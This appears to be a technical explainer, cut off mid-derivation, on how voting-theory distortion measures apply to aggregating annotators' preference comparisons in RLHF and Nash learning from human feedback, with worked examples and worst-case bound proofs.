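# Worst-case distortion and average-case performance in aggregating preferences about model behavior

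## How comparisons from many people become one model's behavior

Distortion is a measure from voting theory for cases where a group must choose one option and the method for choosing uses only which options people prefer, not how strongly they prefer them. It is the highest average utility the group could have had, divided by the average utility the method delivers. Training large language models raises the same problem. Developers train them partly on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers and marks the better one. These people disagree, and some have much more at stake than others, but the same model serves them all.

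### One pass of preference training

After its first training, a language model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant in several further stages, together called post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides these stages into instruction tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Disagreement between people enters at the preference stage, where the classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

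RLHF starts with people comparing a model's responses. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, gave them four to nine responses to rank for each prompt, and broke each ranking into pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors who produced the training labels agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement is presumably carelessness or near-ties, and some of it is a real difference in what people want, but the two can't be told apart from anonymous labels alone.

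Next, the developers fit a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it outputs a single number for a response. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which assumes that a person prefers response x to response y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

Here u(x) is the utility of x for that person, a number between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably the person's comparisons follow their utilities. At β = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and the noise shrinks toward zero as β grows. With β = 5, a person choosing between two responses whose utilities differ by 0.1 picks the better one 62 percent of the time. If the utilities differ by 1, the figure is more than 99 percent.

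Reward fitting uses the same formula but replaces everyone's separate utilities with a single reward function r, whose scale absorbs β. The developers choose r to minimize the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the labels, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted r as the utility function of a "mythical" user, the one person whose tastes would best explain everyone's choices.

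In the last step, the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward only approximates what people want, and optimizing it too strongly produces a model that exploits the reward's errors. Developers therefore keep the model near its starting point, the reference model, by subtracting a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Theorists often replace the penalty with a fixed cap on the divergence, the KL limit. Training produces a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses. For a single prompt, voting theorists would call it a lottery.

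RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model is still in use, for example as one stage of *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open post-training recipe. Its developers used an existing reward model and collected no new labels for it, so any weighing of one annotator against another had happened before they began. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains directly on the comparisons. In the setting that Gölz and colleagues analyze, it produces the same policy as RLHF.

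### Why fitting one reward amounts to holding a vote

If all annotators shared one set of utilities, fitting r would be an ordinary statistical problem of estimating a real quantity from noisy measurements. When their utilities differ, no such quantity exists. Suppose 60 percent of the labels favor x over y. The fit sets r(x) − r(y) to log(60/40), about 0.41, whether every annotator wavers between the two or 60 percent of annotators firmly prefer x and 40 percent firmly prefer y. A procedure that turns conflicting preferences into one ranking is a voting rule, even if its designers didn't intend it to be one.

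For a fixed prompt, developers draw the responses they show to annotators from a sampling distribution μ. The probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response z is p(y ≻ z). The Borda score of y is the average of p(y ≻ z) over rivals z drawn from μ, which is how often y wins against a random rival. The Borda rule, which is old, ranks responses by this score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons produces the same ranking.

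A survey, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives a short proof. Assume unlimited comparisons, and let every response have its own freely adjustable reward. The fitting loss is then the average of −p(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over pairs drawn from μ. Each response y appears in this average both as a possible winner and as a possible loser. Differentiating with respect to r(y), and using the fact that p(y ≻ z) and p(z ≻ y) sum to 1, leaves

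μ(y) × the average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y ≻ z)].

At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to r(y) must be zero for every response y that annotators can encounter. So the win rate that the fitted rewards predict for y, averaged over rivals, equals y's actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over rivals z. Then Borda(y) = f(r(y)), and because f is strictly increasing, rewards rank responses in the same order as Borda scores. Without the KL penalty, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner.

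Practice departs from these assumptions. A real reward model scores all responses through shared parameters, so it cannot adjust one reward without changing others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and co-authors showing that, when rewards are linear in fixed features, the fit can rank y above x even though every annotator prefers x. They also note that many developers first reduce the labels on each pair to a majority verdict. Fitting then follows a different rule, called Copeland, which counts how many head-to-head majority contests each response wins. Borda correctly describes the idealized method, which is what the theory of distortion mostly studies.

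*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colors. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Borda gives a color one point each time a person ranks it above another color, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, and red wins. Yet three of the five people prefer blue to both red and green. If green is removed, blue wins under Borda too, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Red benefits from being acceptable to everyone, and the size of that benefit depends on which other colors are included.

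### Nash learning and the maximal lottery

Blue in this example is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other by majority. The main alternative to RLHF always finds such a response if one exists. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed this method, NLHF, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. It replaces the reward with a fitted preference model, which takes two responses and outputs the probability that a random person prefers the first. Training then looks for a policy that no allowed rival policy beats on average, where "allowed" can mean within the same KL limit. The search is a two-player game in which each player submits a policy and the payoff is the probability of producing the preferred response. Because the game is symmetric, a policy at its Nash equilibrium wins at least half the time against any allowed rival.

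For one prompt, a finite list of responses and no KL penalty, Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that NLHF returns the maximal lottery, which voting theorists have long studied. No other lottery beats it on average in pairwise comparisons. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on that response, so the five people get blue. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. For example, three people with the rankings red–blue–green, green–red–blue and blue–green–red produce a Condorcet cycle, in which red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two to one. The maximal lottery then gives each color a probability of one third, whereas Borda has a three-way tie and an accident of training decides which color the model favors.

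Munos and colleagues describe a population with three types of people in nearly equal numbers, whose pooled preferences form a cycle. A tiny shift in the proportions makes the RLHF policy jump from always giving one response to always giving another, while the Nash policy changes its probabilities only slightly. They regard the Nash policy's mix of responses as better aligned with a diverse population. That judgment is about representation and doesn't establish how much utility people get from the model's responses.

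### What the comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority a little but deprives poorer students of information they depend on.

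In one example, 51 of 100 people rate response x at 0.5 and response y at 0.4, while the other 49 rate x at 0 and y at 1. If everyone picks the response they rate higher, x wins by 51 to 49. Its average utility is 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.255, while y would have given 0.51 × 0.4 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.694. The distortion is therefore 0.694 / 0.255 = 2.72. Using the Borda rule or the maximal lottery would not help, because both follow the majority when there are only two responses.

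Noise in people's choices would help, because under the Bradley–Terry model people with a slight preference choose less consistently than people with a strong one, so the labels contain some information about intensity. With β = 5, x wins only about 32 percent of the pooled comparisons in this population, and both methods choose y. A majority of comparisons favor x only once β exceeds roughly 39.

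A method's distortion on a given population is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, so 1 is perfect. When no population is specified, the method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all populations that the assumptions allow. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the concept in 2006 for elections in which voters rank the candidates. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, proposed applying it to preference training. They warned that it would need to be adapted, since annotators choose noisily and each sees only a tiny fraction of the endless possible texts. Gölz and colleagues then analyzed distortion under Bradley–Terry choices. They found that when each person supplies one comparison, NLHF has the lowest worst-case distortion any method can guarantee, and RLHF has a higher one.

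It is less clear whether that result should decide between the two methods. In the example of the five people and their colors, with no noise in their choices, many sets of utilities fit the same rankings. In population A, the three who like blue best rate blue 1, red 0.9 and green 0, and the other two rate red 1, green 0.5 and blue 0. In population B, the three rate blue 1, red 0.1 and green 0, and the other two rate red 0.2, green 0.1 and blue 0. Both populations produce the same labels, so Borda returns red for both and the maximal lottery returns blue for both.

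| | Average utility of red | Average utility of blue | Distortion of Borda | Distortion of the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 0.94 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.57 |
| Population B | 0.14 | 0.60 | 4.29 | 1 |

The maximal lottery protects against the worse case better than Borda does, since its distortion never exceeds 1.57 here. But if there is good reason to think that nine prompts in ten resemble population A, Borda does better, with an average utility of 0.86 compared with 0.60 for the maximal lottery.

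A worst-case bound holds for every population its assumptions allow, however unlikely. An average-case figure describes the populations one expects or has measured, and guarantees nothing if those expectations are wrong. The gap between the two can be wide. Using people's ratings of four coffees, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured a mean distortion of 1.28 for NLHF in whichever group of tasters fared worst, but the method's worst-case guarantee weakens without limit as β grows. How much weight each figure deserves in choosing an aggregation method depends on how the bound arises and how closely real annotators match its assumptions.

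## Choosing the utility scale and the benchmark

A distortion figure depends on four choices: how to scale different people's utilities, whether the method may randomize, what to compare the method with, and whether to express the loss as a ratio or a difference. Changing one of them can turn an infinite loss into a small one or reverse the ranking of two methods. Most of what theorists know about these choices comes from studying elections in which voters rank all m alternatives without error. For a language model, the alternatives are the candidate responses to a prompt.

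### Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Suppose voters split evenly between alternatives a and b, and the rule breaks the tie in favor of a. If a's supporters rate a at 0.001 and b at 0, while b's supporters rate b at 1 and a at 0, then b has a thousand times the average utility of a. Replacing 0.001 with a smaller positive number can make this ratio arbitrarily large. So with noise-free rankings, a deterministic rule can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best average utility unless some assumption restricts the utilities.

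Theorists usually restrict utilities by normalizing them. The most common convention, unit-sum, makes each person's utilities add up to 1 across all alternatives. Under unit-range, each person rates their best alternative 1 and their worst 0. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* that the worst ratio in the tied election falls to 3 under unit-sum, which forces a's supporters to rate a at 0.5 or more.

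Normalizing gives everyone the same total influence, so nobody can swamp the others by using extreme numbers, but it also erases real differences in what people have at stake. In the earlier example of 51 people who slightly prefer x and 49 who strongly prefer y, the majority's choice had a distortion of 2.72. Rescaling the utilities to unit-sum lowers the distortion to 2.53. Under unit-range, the 51 rate x at 1 and y at 0, so x becomes the better choice and the distortion falls to 1. A developer worried about a minority with a lot to lose would therefore miss the problem by using unit-range.

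Unit-sum has a further drawback for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. Someone who equally likes ten paraphrases of an answer can rate each at most 0.1, while someone whose favorite answer appears once can rate it 1. How much each person's preference counts then depends on the list of candidates.

Gölz and colleagues allow any utilities between 0 and 1 and do not normalize them. Their bounds therefore cover every unit-sum and unit-range population, as well as populations with unequal stakes. They can do without normalization only because their annotators choose noisily.

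### What full rankings can guarantee

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) showed in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* that the Borda rule's distortion is unbounded with noise-free rankings. An example with three voters and four alternatives is enough to show this.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | c | b | d |
| Voter 2 | b | c | d | a |
| Voter 3 | d | c | a | b |

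Borda gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, so c wins with 6 points to 4 for each of the others. Suppose each voter rates their favorite at 1 − ε, c at ε, and the other two at 0. The average utility is ε for c and (1 − ε)/3 for a. The ratio of a's average to c's is (1 − ε)/(3ε), which is 33 for ε = 0.01 and grows without limit as ε shrinks. The ratio also grows without limit under unit-range, with the favorite rated at exactly 1.

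Condorcet-consistent rules, which always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, also have infinite distortion on this profile. Two of the three voters prefer c to a, two prefer it to b, and two prefer it to d, so all of these rules elect c. They include the maximal lottery, even though it can randomize.

The problem arises because nobody ranks c first. Plurality avoids it by electing the alternative that the most voters rank first. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010), in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, give a short proof that plurality loses at most a factor of m² under unit-sum. With n voters, at least n/m of them must rank the winner first. Each of those voters gives it a utility of at least 1/m, because a voter's utilities average 1/m and the favorite cannot be below average. The winner's total utility is therefore at least n/m², and no alternative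 can total more than n.

*Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) proves that no deterministic rule improves on distortion of order m². Anshelevich and colleagues sketch an example in which m − 2 alternatives share the first places equally and the remaining two share the second places. Electing one of those two leads to the same problem as Borda, so the rule must elect some alternative w from the first group. The n/(m − 2) voters who rank w first may be indifferent and rate everything 1/m, while everyone else rates w at 0. Half the voters may divide their utility equally between their favorite and the same second choice, which then totals at least n/4. The ratio of that total to w's is at least m(m − 2)/4, or 20 with ten alternatives.

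Randomizing reduces the loss to order √m, and no lottery can guarantee a lower order. Suppose √m alternatives each get an equal share of first-place votes. Any lottery gives at least one of them, w, a probability of 1/√m or less. If the voters who rank w first rate it 1 and everyone else rates all alternatives 1/m, then w totals at least n/√m, while the lottery's expected total is at most 2n/m, so the loss is at least √m/2. With 100 alternatives, this lower bound is 5, compared with 2,450 for deterministic rules.

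Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, designed a randomized rule with distortion of order √m under both unit-sum and unit-range. It draws on methods for choosing representative committees, in which as many people as possible find an alternative they rank highly. Representation helps because a lottery that neglects a large group does badly if that group cares strongly and everyone else is indifferent. Simpler rules are more sensitive to the scale. The harmonic rule, for example, picks an alternative at random half the time, and otherwise in proportion to a score that gives 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, and so on. Its distortion is of order √(m log m) under unit-sum, but of order m^(2/3) · (log m)^(1/3) under unit-range.

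Asymptotic bounds are a poor guide when annotators compare only three or four responses. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) computed the exact worst-case distortion of a family of randomized scoring rules for up to five alternatives. These values were much lower than the published asymptotic bounds and led to different recommendations about which rule to use.

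Allowing a method to randomize seems natural for language models, which already sample their responses. But the guarantee is about the average over many draws, and a user who asks once gets one draw. It also no longer applies if the developer sets the deployed model to always give its most probable response. Whether randomization is allowed also affects the comparison between the two main training methods, because unconstrained RLHF normally settles on one response and NLHF can mix several. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) shows that mixing has some value even when voters are noisy. For large β, the worst-case distortion is at least about 0.625β for every deterministic rule that uses only rounded pairwise margins, compared with about 0.5β for the maximal lottery.

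### A standard that recommends plurality

With noise-free rankings and the unit-sum scale, plurality has the lowest worst-case distortion of any deterministic rule, up to a constant factor, and RLHF and NLHF both have infinite distortion. Few voting theorists would accept this as a reason to use plurality. It ignores everything below first place, so similar alternatives take votes from each other. If 60 people would be happy with either of two near-identical answers and split evenly between them, an answer that the other 40 like best wins by 40 to 30 to 30. This would happen constantly with a language model, which can paraphrase the same answer in many ways. Plurality also requires knowing each person's favorite among all the responses, which scattered pairwise comparisons do not reveal.

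Gölz and colleagues call such prescriptions "unnatural" and count them as a major drawback of the classical framework. Alipour and Goyal think these prescriptions have limited the framework's influence on the design of real voting systems. The three-voter profile suggests where the standard goes wrong. Everyone ranks c second out of four, but c does badly under the standard because each voter might care about only one alternative and find c worthless. If second choices are usually worth something, c is a good compromise.

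### Distances instead of utilities

Many theorists responded by changing the scale. In metric distortion, voters and alternatives are points in a space, and an alternative is worse for a voter the farther away it is. The aim is to minimize the average distance from voters to the chosen alternative. Distortion is then that average distance divided by the lowest average distance among the available alternatives.

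Worst-case losses are small when preferences are measured as distances. Suppose a is at 0 and b is at 1 on a line, with half the voters at b and the other half at the midpoint, where they are indifferent and vote for a. If the rule breaks the tie in favor of a, the voters' average distance from the winner is 0.75, three times the 0.25 it would have been with b. So no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3, and Anshelevich and colleagues report that plurality matching, a rule by Gkatzelis and co-authors, achieves 3. For randomized rules, Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, put the best known guarantee at 2.13713, close to the best known lower bound of 2.1126.

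These constants come from the triangle inequality, under which the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance by way of a third. Suppose someone asks a model for a dinner recipe. An omnivore is happy with both lentil curry and beef stew, and is at distance 1 from each. A vegetarian is also at distance 1 from the curry. The vegetarian's distance to the stew is then at most 3, by way of the curry and the omnivore, however strongly vegetarians object to beef. Gölz and colleagues make the general point that, under this assumption, if one person likes both x and y, anyone else who likes x must like y too. The assumption may suit differences along a scale, such as how formal a response should be, but it fits badly when one feature of a response is harmless to most people and unacceptable to some.

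A cost ratio also can't replace a utility ratio. If utility is 1 minus cost, costs of 0.03 and 0.01 differ by a factor of 3, but the utilities are 0.97 and 0.99.

A rule can have low distortion on one scale and high distortion on the other. Plurality Veto, a refinement of plurality matching, gives each alternative a token for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing a token from the remaining alternative they like least, until one token is left. With distances, this rule has a distortion of 3, which is optimal. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) proves that under unit-sum its distortion is at least of order n/m, which grows with the number of voters. Plurality does tolerably under unit-sum, but its distortion with distances is 2m − 1.

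### What noisy voters change

Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, kept the distances but let voters make mistakes. In their main model, a voter at distance d(x) from x and d(y) from y ranks x above y with probability

d(y)^θ / (d(x)^θ + d(y)^θ),

where θ is above 1 and a larger θ means less noise. The probability depends on the ratio of the two distances, so doubling every distance changes nothing. The Bradley–Terry model used for language models depends on differences in utility instead.

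The table compares their results for large electorates with the noise-free bounds.

| Rule | Unit-sum utilities, no noise | Distances, no noise | Distances, noisy rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | order m² | 2m − 1 | order m |
| Borda | infinite | 2m − 1 | constant if θ ≤ 2, otherwise order m^(1 − 2/θ) |
| Copeland | infinite | 5 | constant, at most 2 for θ = 2 |
| Plurality Veto | at least order n/m | 3 | at least order m^(1/(1 + θ)) |

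Copeland and Borda improve, while Plurality Veto loses its constant guarantee. Random dictatorship, which elects the top choice of a randomly picked voter, loses its guarantee too. Without noise, its metric distortion is at most 3, better than Copeland's 5. Suppose that every voter is at distance 1 from the best alternative and at distance 10 from each of 100 poor ones, with θ = 2. A voter picks a top choice with probability proportional to 1/d², so each poor alternative is a hundredth as likely to be picked as the best one, and the hundred together are as likely as the best one. Random dictatorship then elects an alternative at an average distance of 5.5 from the voters, when 1 was possible. Pairwise contests are much safer, because the best alternative wins 99 percent of the votes against any single rival.

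Alipour and Goyal found a similar reversal for utilities between 0 and 1 when voters' pairwise choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Noise removes the dependence on m for Borda and Copeland, whose distortion at β = 5 is at most 5.07. With 100 alternatives, plurality's distortion can reach about 49.

This result agrees much better with what voting theorists recommend, but it depends on the form of the noise. Caragiannis and Procaccia considered voters whose utilities sum to one and who each vote for a single alternative at random, with probability equal to its utility. The expected number of votes for an alternative then equals its total utility, so plurality is almost perfect when there are many voters. Noise can therefore make plurality nearly the best rule or one of the worst, depending on how people's choices reflect their utilities. A guarantee that relies on noise needs evidence that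 real annotators err in the assumed way.

### What to compare the method with

In an election, the natural benchmark is the single alternative with the highest average utility. A lottery's average utility is a weighted mean of its alternatives' average utilities, so no lottery can exceed the best alternative, and the benchmark is the same whether or not the method may randomize.

The KL limit complicates the choice of benchmark for language models. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent response (average utility 1) with probability 0.01 and a mediocre one (average utility 0.2) otherwise. With a KL limit of 0.5 (using natural logarithms), training can raise the probability of the excellent response to at most about 0.22, so the best permitted policy has an average utility of about 0.38. Measured against the best single response, this policy has a distortion of 2.65, entirely because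 of the limit.

Gölz and colleagues compare a method with the best policy within the same KL limit, so that best policy has a distortion of 1. This is the right comparison for choosing between two aggregation methods, since both have to respect the limit, but it can't show whether the limit is too tight. At a limit of zero, every method returns the reference model and has a distortion of 1, however bad that model is. A developer who can change the limit also needs a comparison with the best single response.

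A third benchmark compares each group's average utility with what the best policy for that group would give it. This exposes losses that the overall average can hide, but a single policy may be unable to satisfy every group. If two groups want opposite responses and each rates its preferred response 1 and the other 0, any single policy gives at least one group an average utility of 0.5 or less. The distortion for the worse-off group is then at least 2, even if the method knows everyone's utilities. With k groups that each want a different response, it is at least k. High groupwise distortion may therefore be a reason to serve different groups with different policies rather than a sign of poor aggregation.

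Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues study a related standard, proportional fairness, which takes this conflict into account. It requires that no large group get too little utility, given its size and how easily a policy could please it. A lottery can meet this standard exactly when utilities are known, but the best possible guarantee from rankings alone is to meet it within a factor of order log m.

### Ratio or difference

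The alternative to a ratio is regret, which is the best achievable average utility minus the average utility the method achieves. Caragiannis and colleagues analyzed both for noise-free rankings and unit-sum utilities. In the three-voter profile, electing c minimizes the worst-case regret but not the worst-case ratio. If the rule elects c, the ratio can be infinite, but the regret is never more than 1/3, because only one voter prefers any given rival to c. If it elects a, the worst population is one in which voter 1 rates everything 1/4, voter 2 rates b, c and d at 1/3 each, and voter 3 rates d at 1. The average utility is then 0.53 for d and 0.08 for a, which gives a ratio of 6.33 and a regret of 0.44.

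Caragiannis and colleagues prefer regret, partly because the rule with the lowest worst-case regret did best on average in their experiments, even when they measured the results by distortion. The experiments used synthetic and real rankings, and the rules chose sets of alternatives. Regret is less informative as a worst-case guarantee, because the lowest worst-case regret a deterministic rule can achieve when choosing one alternative is 1/2, however many alternatives there are.

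Regret is also easier to add up across prompts. Suppose a model achieves a utility of 0.01 on a prompt where 0.02 was possible, and 0.6 on another where 0.9 was possible. The first prompt has the worse ratio of possible to achieved utility, 2 compared with 1.5, but the model loses thirty times as much utility on the second. A developer who cares about total utility should therefore fix the second prompt first.

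A ratio has the advantage of staying the same when all utilities are multiplied by the same number, but it depends on where zero lies, which comparisons cannot determine. In the population where x has an average utility of 0.255 and y has 0.694, suppose we halve every utility, add 0.5, and double β. Every Bradley–Terry probability stays the same, so the labels look the same too, but the averages become 0.63 and 0.85 and the distortion drops from 2.72 to 1.35. Anyone who reports distortion for a language model should therefore say what a utility of zero stands for, such as a refusal or a useless answer.

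## Deriving the worst-case bound for pairwise comparisons

Gölz and colleagues start their proofs from the curve that converts a person's utilities into choice probabilities. If this curve were a straight line, pooled win rates would rank responses by average utility, and a method with enough labels would lose no average utility. The Bradley–Terry curve bends but stays between two straight lines, and the ratio of their slopes limits how much average utility a method can lose.

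The setting is a single prompt with m possible responses and no KL limit, so RLHF picks the Borda winner and NLHF returns the maximal lottery. As before, utilities lie between 0 and 1 and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, here with the same β for everyone. For each comparison, the developers draw two responses independently from the sampling distribution μ. The bounds hold in the limit of infinitely many annotators, where the observed win rates converge to their true values p(x ≻ y).

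Most examples below use β = 4.595, the natural logarithm of 99, which Gölz and colleagues chose to illustrate their result. With this β, a person who rates one response 1 and another 0 picks the first 99 percent of the time.

### Two lines around the choice curve

Let δ = u(x) − u(y) be the difference between a person's utilities for two responses. The person picks x with probability σ(βδ), which is 1/2 when δ = 0. The curve is steepest there and flattens toward both ends. At β = 4.595, increasing δ from 0 to 0.1 raises the probability from 50 to 61.3 percent, but increasing δ from 0.9 to 1 raises it only from 98.4 to 99 percent.

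Two slopes describe this bend:

- T = β/4 is the slope of the tangent at δ = 0.
- C = σ(β) − 1/2 is the slope of the chord that joins the points of the curve at δ = 0 and δ = 1.

At β = 4.595, T is 1.149 and C is 0.49. For positive δ, the curve lies above the chord and below the tangent, so

Cδ ≤ σ(βδ) − 1/2 ≤ Tδ.

For negative δ the curve is a mirror image, and both inequalities reverse.

The next step is to separate the two utilities. Whichever response the person prefers,

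σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ T·u(x) − C·u(y).

If the person prefers x, the tangent gives an upper limit of T·u(x) − T·u(y). Replacing the second T with the smaller number C can only increase this limit, because u(y) is not negative. If the person prefers y, the chord gives an upper limit of C·u(x) − C·u(y), and replacing the first C with T can only increase this limit. Both cases require nonnegative utilities, so the bound, like the ratio, depends on where zero lies.

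Because the right-hand side is linear in the utilities, averaging over the population is simple. Let U(x) be the average utility of x. Then

p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ T·U(x) − C·U(y),

and swapping the roles of x and y gives

p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≥ C·U(x) − T·U(y).

Gölz and colleagues call this pair of inequalities the linearization lemma. It holds regardless of how utilities vary from person to person or how a person's utilities for different responses are related.

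If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left-hand side of the first inequality is at least zero, so U(y) is at most T/C times U(x). This ratio of slopes is the central quantity in the theory:

D = T/C = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 4.595, D is 2.34, so a response that wins a head-to-head contest has at least 43 percent of the loser's average utility.

D is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when β is large, so noisier annotators give a better guarantee. With a small β, the curve is almost straight between δ = −1 and δ = 1, so win rates track average utilities closely. But developers also need more labels. If everyone prefers x to y by 0.1, x wins 52.5 percent of comparisons at β = 1 and 61.3 percent at β = 4.595, and it takes much more data to distinguish 52.5 percent from 50 than to distinguish 61.3 percent from 50.

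The bound can also be much larger than the actual ratio between average utilities in a particular population. In the earlier example of 51 people who slightly prefer x and 49 who strongly prefer y, x wins most of the comparisons at β = 40. D is then 20, but the ratio is 2.72.

### The maximal lottery uses the lemma once

The maximal lottery π wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every rival. One of those rivals is x*, the response with the highest average utility. Averaging the first inequality over responses drawn from π gives

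0 ≤ T·U(π) − C·U(x*),

so U(x*)/U(π) is at most D.

The method doesn't have to identify x*, because if no rival beats the lottery, the best one doesn't either. The bound doesn't depend on the number of responses or the sampling distribution. The proof requires only that the best policy be among the allowed rivals, so it also applies to training under a KL limit.

### Borda uses it twice

The Borda winner w has the highest average win rate against rivals drawn from μ, but it may lose to x* head to head. The proof therefore has to compare the two responses indirectly, through their rivals. Let Ū be the average utility of a response drawn from μ. Averaging the lemma's two inequalities over rivals gives

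Borda(w) − 1/2 ≤ T·U(w) − C·Ū

Borda(x*) − 1/2 ≥ C·U(x*) − T·Ū.

Since w has at least as high a Borda score as x*,

C·U(x*) ≤ T·U(w) + (T − C)·Ū.

To remove Ū, note that every comparison has one winner and one loser, so Borda scores average 1/2 over μ and the highest score is at least 1/2. The first of the two Borda inequalities then implies that Ū is at most D·U(w). Substituting this gives

U(x*) ≤ D²·U(w).

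Alipour and Goyal found a better bound for larger β by handling the rivals more carefully. In outline, imagine a response that everyone rates 0, and let z be its average win rate against rivals drawn from μ. No part of the choice curve is steeper than the tangent, so w's utility can raise its win rate above z by at most T·U(w). On the other side, x* must exceed z by at least C·(U(x*) − Ū). Since w has at least as high a score as x*, z cancels, leaving

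U(x*) ≤ D·U(w) + Ū ≤ 2D·U(w).

This improves on D² once D exceeds 2, at a β of about 3.83. The older bound, of order β², still appears in the June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues.

Gölz and colleagues also proved a lower bound for Borda that is above D for every β and approaches β as β grows. The table lists its value next to the upper bounds.

| β | Maximal lottery, worst case (D) | Borda, worst case is at least | Borda, at most D² | Borda, at most 2D |
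|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.68 | 4.30 | 4.15 |
| 4.595 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

Without a KL limit, RLHF's guarantee is never more than twice as bad as NLHF's, and the two are almost the same at β = 1. The original bounds allowed a much wider gap at large β. At β = 10, for example, they put Borda's worst case between 8 and 25, and the range is now 8 to 10.

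The population behind the lower bound shows how Borda can do worse than a direct comparison. At β = 4.595, it looks roughly like this:

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.8% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.9% | 0 | 0 | just above 0.01 |

In pairwise contests, c narrowly beats b, and b ties with a. Suppose nearly all the responses shown to annotators are versions of b. Each response's Borda score then depends almost entirely on how it does against b, so c wins. The average utility of c is about 0.0098, compared with 0.031 for a, so the distortion is about 3.1. But a beats c directly, winning 50.8 percent of their comparisons. Since a doesn't lose to any response, a lottery that always returns a is maximal.

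The problem comes from comparing a and c indirectly, through b. The contest between c and b reflects only part of the difference in their average utility, and so does the contest between b and a. Because Borda rarely uses direct comparisons of a and c, it adds the two errors together. A similar pattern could arise in practice if the model that generates the candidates gives nearly the same answer most of the time.

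Gölz and colleagues note that their Borda bounds also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard fits a single Bradley–Terry reward to all the votes, treating each model as an alternative. At β = 4.595, the top-ranked model could therefore have only about a third of another model's average utility. This figure assumes that the site draws the two models independently, but it shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that the loss can be unbounded when the draws aren't independent. The maximal lottery's bound doesn't require independent draws.

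### Why comparisons do not identify average utility

Even with unlimited data, no method can bring the distortion down to 1, and Halpern and colleagues explain why. If each person picked x over y with probability 1/2 + δ/2, where δ is that person's utility for x minus their utility for y, the pooled win rate would exceed 1/2 by exactly half the difference in average utility, and the developer could use it to identify the better response. But for any choice curve that isn't a straight line, two populations with the same win rates can have different average utilities.

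Under the Bradley–Terry model, strong preferences have less influence than they would if influence were proportional to strength. At β = 4.595, a person who prefers x by 1 picks x 49 percentage points more often than chance, while a person who prefers y by 0.01 picks y about 1.15 points more often than chance. The first preference is 100 times as strong as the second but has only 43 times as much influence on the pooled win rate. If there are 43 people of the second kind for each one of the first, x and y each win about half of the comparisons, as they would if nobody had a preference, even though x has more than twice the average utility of y.

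Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, describe the problem in terms of averages. Let q be a person's probability of picking x over y. That person's utility difference is

δ = (1/β) · log(q / (1 − q)).

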